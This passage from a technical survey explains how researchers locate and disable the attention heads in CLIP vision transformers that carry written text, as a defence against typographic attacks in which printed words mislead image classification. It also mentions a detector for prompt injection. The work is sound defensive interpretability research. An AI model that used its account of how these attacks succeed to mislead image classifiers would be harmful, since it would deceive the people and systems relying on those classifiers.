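Here *c*ₖ is the head's contribution for image *k* of *K*, *c*<sub>avg</sub> is its average, and Proj keeps only the part in the space spanned by the chosen text vectors. No formula gives the best set of phrases directly, so the algorithm chooses them one at a time.

1. Start from a pool of candidate descriptions. The researchers asked ChatGPT for general image characteristics, looked at the first results, and then asked for more examples of patterns they had noticed, such as colours and letters. The pool grew to 3,498 sentences.
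2. Encode every sentence with CLIP's text encoder and project the vectors onto the space of the head's outputs.
3. Take the inner product of each sentence with the head's contribution for every image, and choose the sentence whose inner products vary most from image to image.
4. Subtract the chosen direction from all the head's outputs and from all the remaining sentences.
5. Return to step 3 until the list is long enough.

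The subtraction can change which candidate is chosen next, as an invented example shows. Suppose a head's outputs for four images are (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, −1), and the candidates are "letter V" at (1, 0), "letter T" at (0.8, 0.6) and "red" at (0, 1). The variances are 9, 6.12 and 1, so "letter V" is chosen first. After the subtraction, the outputs are (0, 1) or (0, −1), and "letter T" becomes (0, 0.6). Its variance is now 0.36 and that of "red" is 1, so "red" is chosen second, although "letter T" fitted the original outputs much better. Later entries in a list therefore describe what remains after the earlier ones are subtracted, and some may be a poor guide to the head's main role.

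Basile and colleagues proved that TextSpan is nearly the same as simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, a signal-processing method for building a signal from a few standard pieces. The main difference is that TextSpan picks candidates by the variance of the inner products, while the older method uses their total size.

To test whether the phrases capture the important parts of each head's output, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each of the 64 contributions with its projection onto that head's phrases and replaced all other terms with their averages. With 60 phrases per head, accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the intact model. This gives only limited support for the labels, because each head in this model produces just 64 numbers before the output matrix expands them. Its contributions can vary in little more than 64 directions, and 60 phrases nearly span that space regardless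 of their meaning.

Shorter lists are more informative. At every length from 10 to 60, the ChatGPT sentences gave higher accuracy than the same number of common English words or random vectors. A larger pool of 28,767 sentences, written for particular ImageNet classes, did better still with short lists, but most of that advantage was gone by 60 phrases.

### The letters head

Some heads received very uniform lists. The first five descriptions for head 11 in layer 21 are all of places, from the Arizona desert to Seoul. The list for head 1 in layer 22 includes an arch, a triangle, an oval, a rectangle and a sphere. The letters head is head 8 in layer 22, often written L22.H8, with layers and heads counted from zero. Lettering also appears in other heads' lists, usually among unrelated things.

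| Layer and head | First five descriptions, shortened |
|---|---|
| 22, head 8 | letters V, F, D, T and X |
| 23, head 11 | letter N; letter J; serendipitous discovery; fin; unusual angle |
| 20, head 5 | Samoa; urban nostalgia; letter K; Colorado Rockies; serendipitous discovery |
| 20, head 9 | Asian temple; city nightlife; letter R; mosaic; Arabian desert |
| 21, head 4 | dogs; bridge; letter R; dramatic skies; castle walls |
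| 23, head 10 | six subjects; four people; number 3; number 10; number fifteen |

Chance is unlikely to explain why the top five sentences for L22.H8 all name letters. If the pool contained one sentence for each of the 26 letters, a random draw would put only two or three of them in the top fives of all 64 heads, which have 320 places in total. Chance could easily produce a single "letter R" between a bridge and some dramatic skies in another head's list. Head 11 in layer 23 is a better candidate for a second text head, since letters take its first two places.

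Head 10 in layer 23 appears in the paper as a counting head. Its list includes both groups of people and written numbers, so it may respond to "3" on a sign as well as to three people. Basile and colleagues describe it as a head for numbers and found it highly active on MNIST and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street.

The label "letters" doesn't establish what kind of reading is involved. The letters are in the list partly because the researchers had added more of them to the pool. The researchers prompted for general characteristics of images, so a head that carried whole words might still get single letters as its closest match. The list includes five different letters, which is a hint that the head's output varies with the spelling. If the head only detected script, the first letter would leave less of its output to explain. TextSpan was not designed to settle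 this, and a set of rendered words would be a more suitable test.

The paper's main table lists the five phrases for textures under head 12 in layer 23, but the appendix lists them under head 0 in layer 22. Anyone who plans to switch off a head by its published number should therefore recompute the head's descriptions first.

### How far the finding extends

Basile and colleagues examined the letters head with a second method, using the same OpenCLIP ViT-L and the same pool of sentences. Their result is therefore a check on TextSpan, but it doesn't show whether other models have such a head. They computed each head's principal components, the directions along which its output varies most, and searched for phrases that match the first component alone. For L22.H8, the phrases were almost the same as TextSpan's. The similarity between the two lists was nearly five standard deviations above that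 of a typical phrase in the pool.

The descriptions of the same head's second component are less consistent: the letters G and J, Monument Valley, a fantasy world and a labyrinth. In the late layers, the first component accounts for only about 10% of a head's variation on average. A label that correctly describes the first component can therefore leave most of the head's output undescribed. If L22.H8 is typical in this respect, removing it would also remove information about things other than letters.

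The head also behaves differently at the patches than at the class token. At the patches, the phrases for its strongest component include landscapes, pyramids and "italic text", and single letters appear only in the second component. Of all the heads in the last four layers, it had the least similarity between its outputs at the class token and at the patches. This is a reason to distinguish removing a head's output at the class token from removing it everywhere.

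Basile and colleagues also tested whether a few heads could do a whole task. For each dataset, they kept the 5% of heads (about 19 of 384 in ViT-L) whose output agreed best with the model's overall output in the directions of the class names, and set everything else to zero. On OpenCLIP's ViT-L, accuracy rose from 54% to 84% on MNIST and from 41% to 57% on SVHN, but fell from 97% to 96% on CIFAR-10, which shows ordinary objects. Random selections of the same size averaged 25% on MNIST. Evidently, a small group of heads carried the information about digits, and the rest of the sum obscured it.

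This pattern was weaker in other encoders. For OpenAI's ViT-L, the same selection raised accuracy by one point on MNIST and seven on SVHN, but for OpenAI's ViT-B it lowered SVHN accuracy from 52% to 44%. Digits are also easier than words because there are only ten.

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, extended the decomposition to five other vision transformers. Three (DeiT, Swin and MaxViT) were trained on ImageNet's class labels, and two (DINO and DINOv2) were trained on images alone. Their program works backwards through the calculation of the image vector, splitting the vector into contributions at every linear step and stopping at non-linear ones. Because these models have no text encoder, they trained a linear map for each component to convert its contribution into a vector in CLIP's space. A penalty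 keeps the maps close to rotations, so that features that are strong in a component stay strong after mapping.

The resulting labels are less reliable than those for CLIP. For DeiT, the team compared them with labels computed directly from the model's own classifier, using ImageNet class names as candidates. On average, 18.5% of the top ten names matched exactly, versus 8% when all components shared a single map.

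Balasubramanian and colleagues scored components for eight kinds of feature, including colour, location and fabric, but not lettering, so their results don't show whether these models have letter heads. Two of their findings are reasons for caution about assuming one head per property. Many components encoded the same feature, and in Swin and MaxViT single components responded only weakly to any feature, while groups of components encoded features well.

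The concentration in late layers may not be universal either. Averaging out the last few layers brought ImageNet accuracy to zero for CLIP and DINOv2. In the models trained on ImageNet, accuracy declined gradually and reached zero only after more than half the layers had been averaged out.

### Labels and causes

A text label describes how a head's output varies over a set of photographs, but it doesn't show that a misleading word changes CLIP's answer through that head. Other heads might carry the same word, or the variation that TextSpan found might be too small to change a classification. Liu and colleagues call the earlier observations of heads that respond to letters superficial, and argue that researchers need to intervene on heads to find out what effects those heads have.

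Gandelsman and colleagues did run one such test, on location heads. They used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photos pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where models tend to judge the bird by its background. Averaging the contributions of the heads they had labelled as concerned with location raised ViT-L's accuracy on the worst group, land birds on water, from 47.7% to 72.9%. As a control, they averaged ten random heads, and the best of five attempts reached 57.7%. Random heads therefore gave two-fifths of the improvement, but the rest suggests that the labels do pick out heads that matter.

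The benefit was smaller for other models, with worst-group accuracy rising from 45.6% to 57.5% for ViT-B and from 37.2% to 43.3% for ViT-H. In ViT-H, accuracy for water birds on water fell from 69.8% to 62.3% because the background had been a useful clue for them. The paper contains no similar experiment on the letters head and typographic attacks. Hufe and colleagues later ran one on other selected heads by changing how much those heads attend to the patches.

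### Heads that act through later layers

A head can also matter while having little or no direct effect. Suppose a head in layer 13 of ViT-L copies a written word from the patches to the class token, in a form that the final projection mostly discards. A later MLP or head then converts it into something that raises the score for "pizza". The sum attributes this increase to the later component, so the head in layer 13 appears to contribute almost nothing, even though the attack would fail without it. A head that only moves information between patches has no direct effect, because the sum includes only what is added to the class token.

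Replacing the direct terms of the early layers with their averages would not reveal either head, because later layers would still use the heads' real outputs. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge this and leave indirect effects to future work. The problem is smaller for L22.H8 because it is in the second-to-last layer, where little computation remains that could transform its output.

There is some evidence that middle layers matter for reading. Hufe and colleagues printed wrong labels on photographs and trained linear probes to identify the printed label from the class token at each layer. In models from ViT-B to ViT-bigG, the probes did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply in the second half, whereas probes for the object improved gradually. TextSpan covered the last four layers of a 24-layer model, and the second half starts eight layers before those, at layer 12. In ViT-B,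 the probes' accuracy rose sharply only after the layers containing heads that attend unusually strongly to lettering.

Attention blocks generally made the printed label easier to recover and MLPs made it harder, which supports the focus on heads. Finding text heads in the middle layers requires a measure that works before the final vector exists, such as how much a head attends to the lettering. It then requires a test that removes the head and lets the later layers recompute their outputs.

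## Ranking heads by how much text they carry

ViT-L/14 has 384 attention heads. TextSpan's phrase lists suggest that a few heads in the late layers deal with lettering, but they don't measure how much information about a written word each head passes to the class token. Anyone who wants to switch off the text heads needs that measure and needs to know which layers to search.

### Where the word reaches the class token

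Hufe and colleagues trained linear probes on the class token and found that the printed word becomes readable abruptly in the second half of the network. The class token therefore seems to receive the word within a few layers, which makes a search for the responsible heads more promising than if the word became readable gradually, as the object does.

The photographs came from ImageNet-100, so each probe had 100 possible answers and guessing would be right about 1% of the time. At the last layer, the word probes were more than 99% accurate in every model.

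The 99% figure comes from an easy task. The same 100 labels appeared in training and testing, in three fonts, and a probe could tell many of them apart by their length or a few letters. The result shows that the final class token distinguishes these strings, but the random-string test by Materzyńska and colleagues is better evidence that CLIP encodes spelling in general.

Within a layer, attention blocks tended to raise the probes' accuracy and MLPs tended to lower it. A second measurement on ViT-B gave a similar pattern. It was the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance in the class token's state at each layer. This number generally rose after attention blocks and fell after MLPs, most clearly in layers 3 to 7. But near the end, the MLPs of layers 9 and 11 raised it, and the attention block of layer 11 sharply lowered it.

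Hufe and colleagues suggest that the MLPs compress or discard information. The probes can't distinguish compression from loss, because an MLP could keep the word in a form that a linear classifier can't easily decode. The probes were also applied only to the class token, so they would not detect it if MLPs at the patches turned strokes into letters before any head copied the result. The results therefore don't rule out a role for MLPs in reading.

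### Measuring attention to lettering

To score individual heads, Hufe and colleagues adapted an idea from language models. *Attention Tracker* (2024) detects prompt injection, in which someone hides new instructions in a model's input, by measuring how much attention certain heads still pay to the original instruction. The Typographic Attention Score measures how much of a head's attention falls on lettering:

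$$T(h) = \sum_{x}\,\frac{\sum_{t\in S_x} a_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_{t} a_{h,t}(x)}$$

Here *a* is the class token's attention to patch *t* in head *h* for image *x*. The numerator sums over *S*<sub>x</sub>, the patches with text, and the denominator sums over all patches. Both sums exclude the class token's attention to itself, so the fraction is the share of patch attention that goes to text.

The scoring set is 10,000 Unsplash photographs with text added at the bottom centre. The team counted the two lowest rows of patches as the text region. In a 14 × 14 grid, these rows contain 28 of the 196 patches, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give them 14.3% of it. The formula sums this share over all the images, so this head would score about 1,429. Averaging instead would not change the ranking.

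Suppose instead that a head puts 50% of its attention on the class token, 30% on the bottom two rows and 20% on the remaining patches. Its share for each image is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. A head that puts 99% on the class token, 0.6% on the bottom rows and 0.4% elsewhere also gets 60%, although it copies very little from the text. The score therefore measures how a head divides its attention among the patches, not how much attention they receive in total.

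In ViT-B, most heads showed no particular preference for the text region. A few, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the mean. Because the text is always at the bottom of the picture, the score could also pick out heads that favour that area whether or not it contains text. Subtracting each head's score on the same photographs without text would remove this effect.

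The top-scoring head in ViT-B, head 5 in layer 6, responds to the presence of text. Hufe and colleagues found that its total attention to all patches was consistently higher on images with added words. On the original ImageNet-100 images, the totals formed two clusters, and the images in the higher cluster contained incidental text such as watermarks and copyright tags. When an image has no text, the head apparently puts more of its attention on the class token, which then serves as an attention sink, a default place for attention that isn't needed elsewhere.

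This total detected added text with a ROC-AUC of 0.887, which means that a randomly chosen image with added text had an 88.7% probability of getting a higher value than a randomly chosen original. Chance would be 50%. The figure probably understates how well the head detects writing, because an original photograph counts as having no text even if it has a watermark. A linear classifier trained for the same task reached 1.0, but it labelled many originals that contained writing as free of text. It had evidently learned what the added text looks like, whereas the head also responds to text that was already in the photographs.

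### Attention does not show what a head copies

A head copies a transformed vector from each position, multiplied by the attention weight, but the attention score uses only the weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that a position whose transformed vector is close to zero contributes almost nothing, however large its weight.

This happens in the language model BERT. Its heads attend heavily to the markers that separate passages, but the transformed vectors for these markers are short. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between attention weight and vector length, which ranges from 1 (same order) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite order). It was −0.69 for the separators, so the two factors partly cancel out. For tokens other than special markers, commas and full stops, it was −0.06. Attention weights are therefore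 badly misleading for some positions, but not systematically misleading for most. The experiments don't show whether lettering in a picture behaves like the separators or like ordinary tokens.

Vector length wouldn't show whether a head carries text either, because a long vector copied from a patch with lettering could describe the colour of the paper. Liu and colleagues make the same objection to the attention score, since a patch with text may receive high attention while the head passes on something other than the text. They illustrate it with two ViT-B/16 heads, head 7 in layer 10 and head 1 in layer 11, whose attention maps are scattered over the image although the information they extract comes mostly from the lettering. The attention score would underrate both as text heads. The examples cover only two heads on two images, so they show that such mismatches occur but not how often.

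The objection applies more to the ranking than to the final choice of heads. Hufe and colleagues try heads in order of their score and select only those whose removal improves accuracy under attack.

### Attribution along random directions

*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, published in July 2026, combines attention with the content that a head copies. The method takes a direction **u** in the space of the head's output and asks which patches push the output that way. If **v**ⱼ is the value vector at position *j* and *V*ⱼ(**u**) is its inner product with **u**, the strength of the direction in the head's output is

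$$F(\mathbf{u}) = \sum_{j} A_j\,V_j(\mathbf{u})$$

The attribution of position *j* is the gradient of this strength with respect to *s*ⱼ, the position's attention score before the softmax:

$$\frac{\partial F(\mathbf{u})}{\partial s_j} = A_j\big(V_j(\mathbf{u}) - F(\mathbf{u})\big)$$

The subtraction comes from the softmax, whose weights must sum to 1, so more attention to one position means less for the others. A position gets a positive attribution only if it contains more of the direction than the head's current weighted average.

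The invented example below has one class token, one patch with lettering and one patch showing an object. The two cases have the same attention weights but different values.

| Position | Attention | Value, case A | Attribution, case A | Value, case B | Attribution, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0.2 | 0 | −0.148 | 0 | −0.080 |
| Lettering | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.130 | 0.2 | −0.100 |
| Object | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.018 | 1.0 | 0.180 |

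The lettering receives 62.5% of the attention to patches in both cases, so both have the same attention score. But in case B, more attention to the lettering would weaken the direction.

The method turns these attributions into a score by averaging the positive ones over the patches with text (mask **m**⁺) and over the other patches (mask **m**⁻):

$$\mathrm{MAS}(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{m}) = \frac{\sum_j \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial F(\mathbf{u})}{\partial s_j}\right)m_j}{\sum_j m_j}, \qquad \mathrm{nTAS}(\mathbf{u}) = \frac{\mathrm{MAS}(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{m}^{+})}{\mathrm{MAS}(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{m}^{+})+\mathrm{MAS}(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{m}^{-})}$$

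ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and both masks leave out the class token. The normalized Text Attribution Score (nTAS) is 0.130/0.148, or 0.88, in case A and 0 in case B. Each average is per patch, so a larger text area doesn't by itself raise the score.

The directions themselves are random. For each head, the program draws 16 per dimension, which makes 1,024 for a head that outputs 64 numbers. The paper compares this to a lottery in which a few tickets happen to point along a written-word feature. Let α be the strength of that feature in the text patch where it is weakest, and ξ the largest amount of unrelated content in any patch. If the signal only has to exceed the interference, the paper's estimate of the chance that one direction works simplifies to

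$$p \approx N^{-2(\xi/\alpha)^2}$$

for *N* positions. With 197 positions and interference half as strong as the feature, *p* is about 7%, and 41 random directions give a 95% chance of at least one success. If the interference is as strong as the feature, *p* falls to 1 in 38,809 and the same confidence requires about 116,000 directions. The argument therefore works only for heads in which lettering is already the dominant content.

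The final score doesn't actually depend on finding a winning ticket, because it averages over all the directions. For a random **u**, the difference *V*ⱼ(**u**) − *F*(**u**) is normally distributed around zero, with a spread proportional to the distance between **v**ⱼ and the head's output **o**. The average positive attribution of a patch is therefore proportional to

$$A_j\,\lVert \mathbf{v}_j-\mathbf{o}\rVert$$

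This description of the score is approximate because the method takes a ratio for each direction before averaging. It suggests that the score mainly measures how much attention a text patch gets and how much its content differs from the rest of what the head copies. The attention score doesn't include that difference in content, but the difference doesn't identify the content as a word.

The procedure prints text along a random edge of each of 1,280 images, in a strip 20% of the width, and searches the last fifth of the layers. It selects heads that score at least one standard deviation above the average for their layer. On one A100 graphics processor, this took 7.5 seconds for ViT-B/16 and 45.7 seconds for ViT-bigG/14.

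The threshold matters little near this default. On ViT-H/14, thresholds of 0.5, 1 and 2 standard deviations selected 24, 15 and 4 heads, and suppressing them gave accuracies of 75.9%, 76.3% and 66.5% on RTA-100. The scores were already fairly stable with eight directions per dimension. Across four random seeds, accuracy on the attack test sets had a standard deviation of at most 3.7 points, and 0.0 for ViT-B/16. This stability is expected if averaging over directions works as described above.

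The method searches only late layers, so it may miss some text heads. In the second half of ViT-B/16, heads with high scores are spread fairly evenly over the layers. In ViT-H/14, the search starts at layer 26, but the paper describes a "dark zone" from layer 22 to layer 26, which implies that some high-scoring heads come before layer 22. Head 5 in layer 6 of ViT-B, which has the highest attention score, is also outside the range searched in its model.

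### A sparse dictionary for each head

Liu and colleagues replace the random directions with learned ones. A sparse dictionary is a trained model that rewrites a vector as a small number of active features, or latents, chosen from a large collection. Theirs gives each head its own encoder **W**ᵢ, which sees only that head's output **x**ᵢ. A shared decoder then uses the latents of all the heads to predict **o**, which here is what the whole attention block adds to the residual stream:

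$$\mathbf{a}_i = \mathbf{W}_i\mathbf{x}_i+\mathbf{b}_i, \qquad \mathbf{z} = \sigma(\mathbf{a}_1,\dots,\mathbf{a}_h), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{o}} = \mathbf{D}\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{d}$$

**D** is the decoder's matrix, and **b**ᵢ and **d** are learned offsets. Training minimizes the squared difference between **o** and its prediction. The function σ keeps the 128 largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Each head has 64 dimensions and gets 16 latents per dimension, or 1,024 in total, so a ViT-B/16 layer with 12 heads has 12,288. The team trained one dictionary for each of the last layers on ImageNet images, without the class labels.

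One can see what a latent represents by looking at the images that activate it most. In ViT-B/16, two latents in heads 7 and 8 of layer 10 respond to product labels, book lettering, watermarks and engraved plaques, even though the objects in these pictures have little in common. By contrast, two latents in head 4 of the same layer each respond to pictures of similar objects.

The Clarity Score expresses this difference as a number. It comes from *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), which introduced it as a measure of how easily a person can recognize the common theme in a set of example images. For a latent *c* with *N* top images whose CLIP vectors are **e**₁ to **e**<sub>N</sub>, it is the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

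$$\mathrm{CS}(c) = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(\mathbf{e}_i,\mathbf{e}_j)$$

The latents for lettering in heads 7 and 8 have scores of 0.23 and 0.27, and those in head 4 have scores of 0.70 and 0.72. Liu and colleagues average the scores of all the latents in each head and select the heads whose average is more than one standard deviation below the mean for their layer. This requires no labels and no images with added text.

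The SemanticLens paper warns that the Clarity Score can also be low because the example images have distracting backgrounds or the concept is abstract. For example, a latent for blur or symmetry might activate on images as varied as those with text. The score also relies on CLIP placing two images far apart if they share only a written word. This assumption is questionable because written words can mislead CLIP, but it can still hold if the words in the scoring images are all different.

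The second score uses the text attribution formula from the random-direction method, with the latent's encoder vector in place of **u**. It builds on *From What to How* (2025), which computes how much individual latents contribute to CLIP's output for a given image. The two lettering latents described above each have an nTAS of 0.92, and the two in head 4 have 0.07 and 0.08. A head's score is again the average over its latents. Computing this score requires images with text added in known positions, and the team also used a small set of attacked images to choose its threshold.

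The two scores agree in the late layers, although one compares whole images and the other traces attributions to patches. Across five models, the last fifth of the layers contains 29 attention blocks, and in all 29, heads with lower clarity tended to have higher text attribution. This is weaker evidence than 29 independent tests, because layers of the same model aren't independent. In early layers the relation fluctuated around zero. The agreement makes blur or symmetry a less likely explanation for low clarity in late heads, but both scores could still be wrong about the same heads.

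### Comparing the rankings with measured effects

To check the scores directly, Liu and colleagues suppressed one head at a time and measured how much accuracy improved on attacked images. They computed the rank correlation between these improvements and the scores from each method. For comparison, they trained a monolithic dictionary of the same size, in which each latent can draw on all the heads of a layer, and assigned each latent to the head that contributes most to it. They also tested a gradient ratio, computed without a dictionary, that measures the text's share of the attribution for each head.

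| Score | Dictionary | ViT-B/16 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | per head | 0.712 | 0.404 |
| Clarity | monolithic | 0.494 | 0.116 |
| Text attribution (nTAS) | per head | 0.569 | 0.350 |
| Text attribution (nTAS) | monolithic | 0.576 | 0.340 |
| Gradient ratio | none | 0.654 | 0.403 |

Clarity with per-head dictionaries has the highest correlation for both models, though it ties with the gradient ratio for ViT-H/14. It is a good guide to the most effective heads in ViT-B/16, where its top six include five of the actual top six. It is a mediocre guide in the larger ViT-H/14, where its top 24 include 11 of the actual top 24, compared with about six for a random ranking.

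The differences between the scores are less certain than they appear in the table, because ViT-B/16 has only 24 heads in its last two layers. With so few heads, the true value could be roughly 0.4 to 0.9 for the score of 0.712, and 0.2 to 0.8 for the score of 0.569. The scores rank the same heads, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than these ranges imply, but not precise enough to show which score is best.

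Clarity's correlation also depends on the number of scoring images. It was 0.712 with 50,000 unlabelled photographs, 0.658 with 5,000 and 0.553 with 1,000. The 5,000-image result is about the same as the gradient ratio's. The order of the heads is stable with fewer images, since different samples of 1,000 gave rankings that correlated at 0.90 or more. Retraining the ViT-B/16 dictionaries from new random seeds gave correlations of at least 0.989 and the same selected heads.

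The comparison does not include Hufe and colleagues' attention score, so it can't show whether attention predicts the effect of removing a head any worse than the newer scores do. Liu and colleagues describe rankings by attention as noisy, especially in deep models. The measured effects are also an imperfect standard, because if two heads carry the same word, suppressing either one alone may change little, and both will then look unimportant.

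Someone who only wants to find text heads has little need for the dictionary, because the gradient ratio does as well or nearly as well without training one. With text attribution, the monolithic dictionary ranks heads about as accurately as the per-head version, and suppressing the group it selected gave a gain about two points larger. It also reproduces the attention block's output better, leaving 6.8% to 9.4% of the variance unexplained in ViT-B/16, compared with 8.8% to 12.0% for the per-head version.

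The per-head dictionary is useful for finding text heads without any added text. The Clarity Score requires each latent to have example images and belong to a known head. In the monolithic dictionary, the dominant head supplied only 10% to 14% of a typical latent, compared with 6% to 8% under an even split. Assigning such a latent to one head is close to arbitrary, so Clarity's correlations fell. The example images also let a person check what a head responds to, which a single number for the head does not.

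These examples suggest that different text heads handle different text. In ViT-B/16, the attributions of head 7 in layer 10 covered the word "cauliflower" in one picture but missed "pot" in another. Those of head 11 in layer 11 covered "pot" well and "cauliflower" only partly. One word was a neon sign and the other a handwritten note, so the examples don't show whether the heads differ in the words they handle or in the kinds of lettering.

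### Scrambled glyphs and plain borders

A score that measures reading should depend on whether the added text is legible. Liu and colleagues replaced the real words in their scoring images with scrambled glyphs, which look like script but spell nothing. The resulting nTAS ranking correlated with the original at 0.978 for ViT-B/16 and 0.794 for ViT-H/14. It also predicted the measured effects slightly better, with correlations of 0.622 and 0.385, compared with 0.569 and 0.350 for the original ranking.

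The score therefore detects script, whether or not it is readable. The heads it selects may still be able to identify words. A head that passes on the spelling of "pizza" may respond just as strongly to scrambled glyphs but copy a different vector. The score would hardly change, because it measures where the attribution falls and averages over the latents.

The team also replaced the text with borders of the same shape that contained a texture, a solid colour or nothing. For ViT-H/14, the correlation between the score and the measured effects fell to 0.175 or less, compared with 0.35 to 0.39 with lettering. The score in that model therefore depends on the lettering and not just on the border.

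For ViT-B/16, solid and blank borders gave a correlation of about 0.55, almost as high as the 0.569 for real words, while the texture gave 0.37. A solid or blank strip therefore ranks this model's late heads about as well as a strip with words. Liu and colleagues conclude that the smaller model's text heads overlap with heads that attend to borders in general. A score based on text at the edge of the image can't separate the two kinds of head. Text over the middle of a photograph would be a better test and closer to the handwritten notes in the attack test sets.

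### Repeated words and the Clarity Score

The Clarity Score should fail if many scoring images contain the same word, because CLIP will then rate those images as similar. Liu and colleagues tested this on 2,500 images by changing only the added text. They also used DINOv2 to measure the similarity of the same top images. DINOv2 was trained on images without captions, so it should be less likely to group pictures by a shared word. The table shows each score's rank correlation with the measured effects.

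| Added to the scoring images | B/16, CLIP | B/16, DINOv2 | H/14, CLIP | H/14, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.611 | 0.522 | 0.280 | 0.206 |
| Overlay without text | 0.610 | 0.555 | 0.251 | 0.177 |
| Scrambled glyphs | 0.528 | 0.700 | 0.401 | 0.313 |
| One repeated word | 0.479 | 0.590 | 0.135 | 0.230 |
| Words from a set of 5 | 0.166 | 0.592 | 0.000 | 0.284 |
| Words from a set of 100 | 0.329 | 0.480 | 0.190 | 0.306 |

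With five words, the score becomes nearly useless for ViT-B/16 and entirely useless for ViT-H/14. Five words do more damage than one, probably because a latent can't separate images by their text when every image has the same word. When there are several words, a latent can respond more strongly to images that contain one of them. CLIP rates these images as similar, so the latent appears to represent an object.

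The team observed this selectivity directly in the test with 100 words. In layer 11 of ViT-B/16, 69% of the latents that respond to text had the same word on at least half of their ten top images. In the last six layers of ViT-H/14, the figure was between 49% and 78%. Latents whose top images shared a word more often tended to have higher Clarity Scores, with a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.90. These latents distinguish between words, or at least between their shapes, so the heads they belong to do more than detect the presence of text.

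With DINOv2, the correlations stay roughly in their normal range in every condition. The top images are still informative, and only CLIP's measure of their similarity fails. DINOv2 is a safer choice, but it does slightly worse on images without added text.

An attacker would struggle to exploit this weakness because the model's owner chooses the scoring images. The problem could still arise by accident if those images are stock photographs that share the same few watermarks.

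### Testing connections instead of scoring heads

All of these scores treat a head as one unit and ignore what later layers do with its output. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) instead select connections between components. Their method, Vi-CD, treats the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs. Each connection carries one component's contribution through the residual stream to a later component.

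To find out which connections a task needs, the method uses activation patching. It runs the model on a clean image *x* and on a corrupted version *x̃* without the relevant information, for example a photograph of a zebra in which another program has painted over the animal. The input to component *v* is then a mixture of both runs:

$$\mathrm{in}_v = \sum_{u}\Big(i_{uv}\,r_u(x) + (1-i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde{x})\Big)$$

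Here *r*<sub>u</sub> is the contribution of an earlier component *u*, and *i*<sub>uv</sub> is 1 if the connection from *u* to *v* is still in the circuit and 0 otherwise. The program removes one connection at a time and keeps it out if the score of the target class barely changes. Żukowska and colleagues apply the same procedure to pairs of images with and without the misleading text to find the connections behind a typographic attack.

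The procedure can find components that act only through later layers, including MLPs, and it doesn't depend on the assumption that a head attending to lettering is reading it. The computation required grows with the number of connections. To reduce that number, the heads in each layer share a single input node, which leaves about 2,000 candidate connections in a model with 12 layers of 12 heads. The result can therefore show which earlier heads send information to a layer's attention block, but not which head in that block uses it.

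## Switching the text heads off

The scores described so far rank heads without changing the model. To test whether CLIP's wrong answers depend on the top-ranked heads, researchers switch those heads off and classify the attacked images again. They must choose what to replace each head's output with, at which positions, and whether to do this for every image.

### What replaces the head's output

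Hufe and colleagues use the simplest replacement, setting to zero the vector that each head in the circuit adds to the class token. This also removes whatever the head adds for every image, with or without text, so the later layers receive an input unlike any in training.

Mean ablation, which Gandelsman and colleagues used on layers and location heads, replaces an output with its average over a set of images, so it keeps the part that is constant across images. If many of those images contain signs or watermarks, the average still carries some information about text.

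A third option changes the head's attention instead of its output. Hufe and colleagues set the class token's attention to itself to a chosen value α and rescale its attention to the patches so that the weights still sum to 1:

$$a'_0 = \alpha, \qquad a'_i = a_i\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\sum_{j\geq 1} a_j} \quad \text{for } i \geq 1$$

Position 0 is again the class token. Suppose its attention weights are 0.1 on itself and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 on three patches. The patch weights sum to 0.9. Setting α to 0.4 leaves 0.6 for the patches, so we multiply each patch weight by 0.6/0.9 to get 0.4, 0.133 and 0.067. Setting α to 1 reduces all three to zero.

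The last column of the table shows how much the head then adds to the match with "pizza". In this example, the first patch shows the written word, and the transformed values of the four positions match "pizza" by 0.1, 1.0, 0.2 and 0. These numbers and the average in the last row are invented.

| Setting | Class token | Lettering | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Match to "pizza" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.65 |
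| α = 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.71 |
| α = 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.133 | 0.067 | 0.47 |
| α = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Output set to zero | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Output set to its average | – | – | – | – | 0.15 |

At α = 1 the head still writes the class token's own transformed value, so the result in the table is 0.10 and not zero. Redirecting the attention has almost the same effect as zeroing the output if that vector is short, as Kobayashi and colleagues found for the separators in BERT, but the effects can differ a good deal if it is long. If a head in an earlier layer has already copied the written word into the class token, a redirected head could also pass some of that information on, which a zeroed head could not.

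The top-scoring text head in ViT-B puts more of its attention on the class token when a picture has no writing. The advantage of redirection with α = 1 is that such a head then gives the later layers roughly what they would receive from a picture without text. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* and Liu and colleagues both use redirection with α = 1 as their defence for CLIP, while Hufe and colleagues' defence, Dyslexify, sets the output to zero. When these defences give different results, the cause may be the choice of heads or the way of switching them off.

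### Which positions and which images

All three methods change only what the selected heads write to the class token. The heads still write their usual output to the patches, so information about the word remains there and a later head outside the circuit can copy it. Changing only the class token may be enough for zero-shot classification, because CLIP builds its image vector from that token alone.

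Chat models usually take the patch tokens from the image encoder, and many of their encoders have no class token to redirect attention to. For these models, Liu and colleagues set the selected heads' output to zero at every position. This is less targeted than redirecting attention, because a head may do something else at the patch tokens, as the letters head in ViT-L does.

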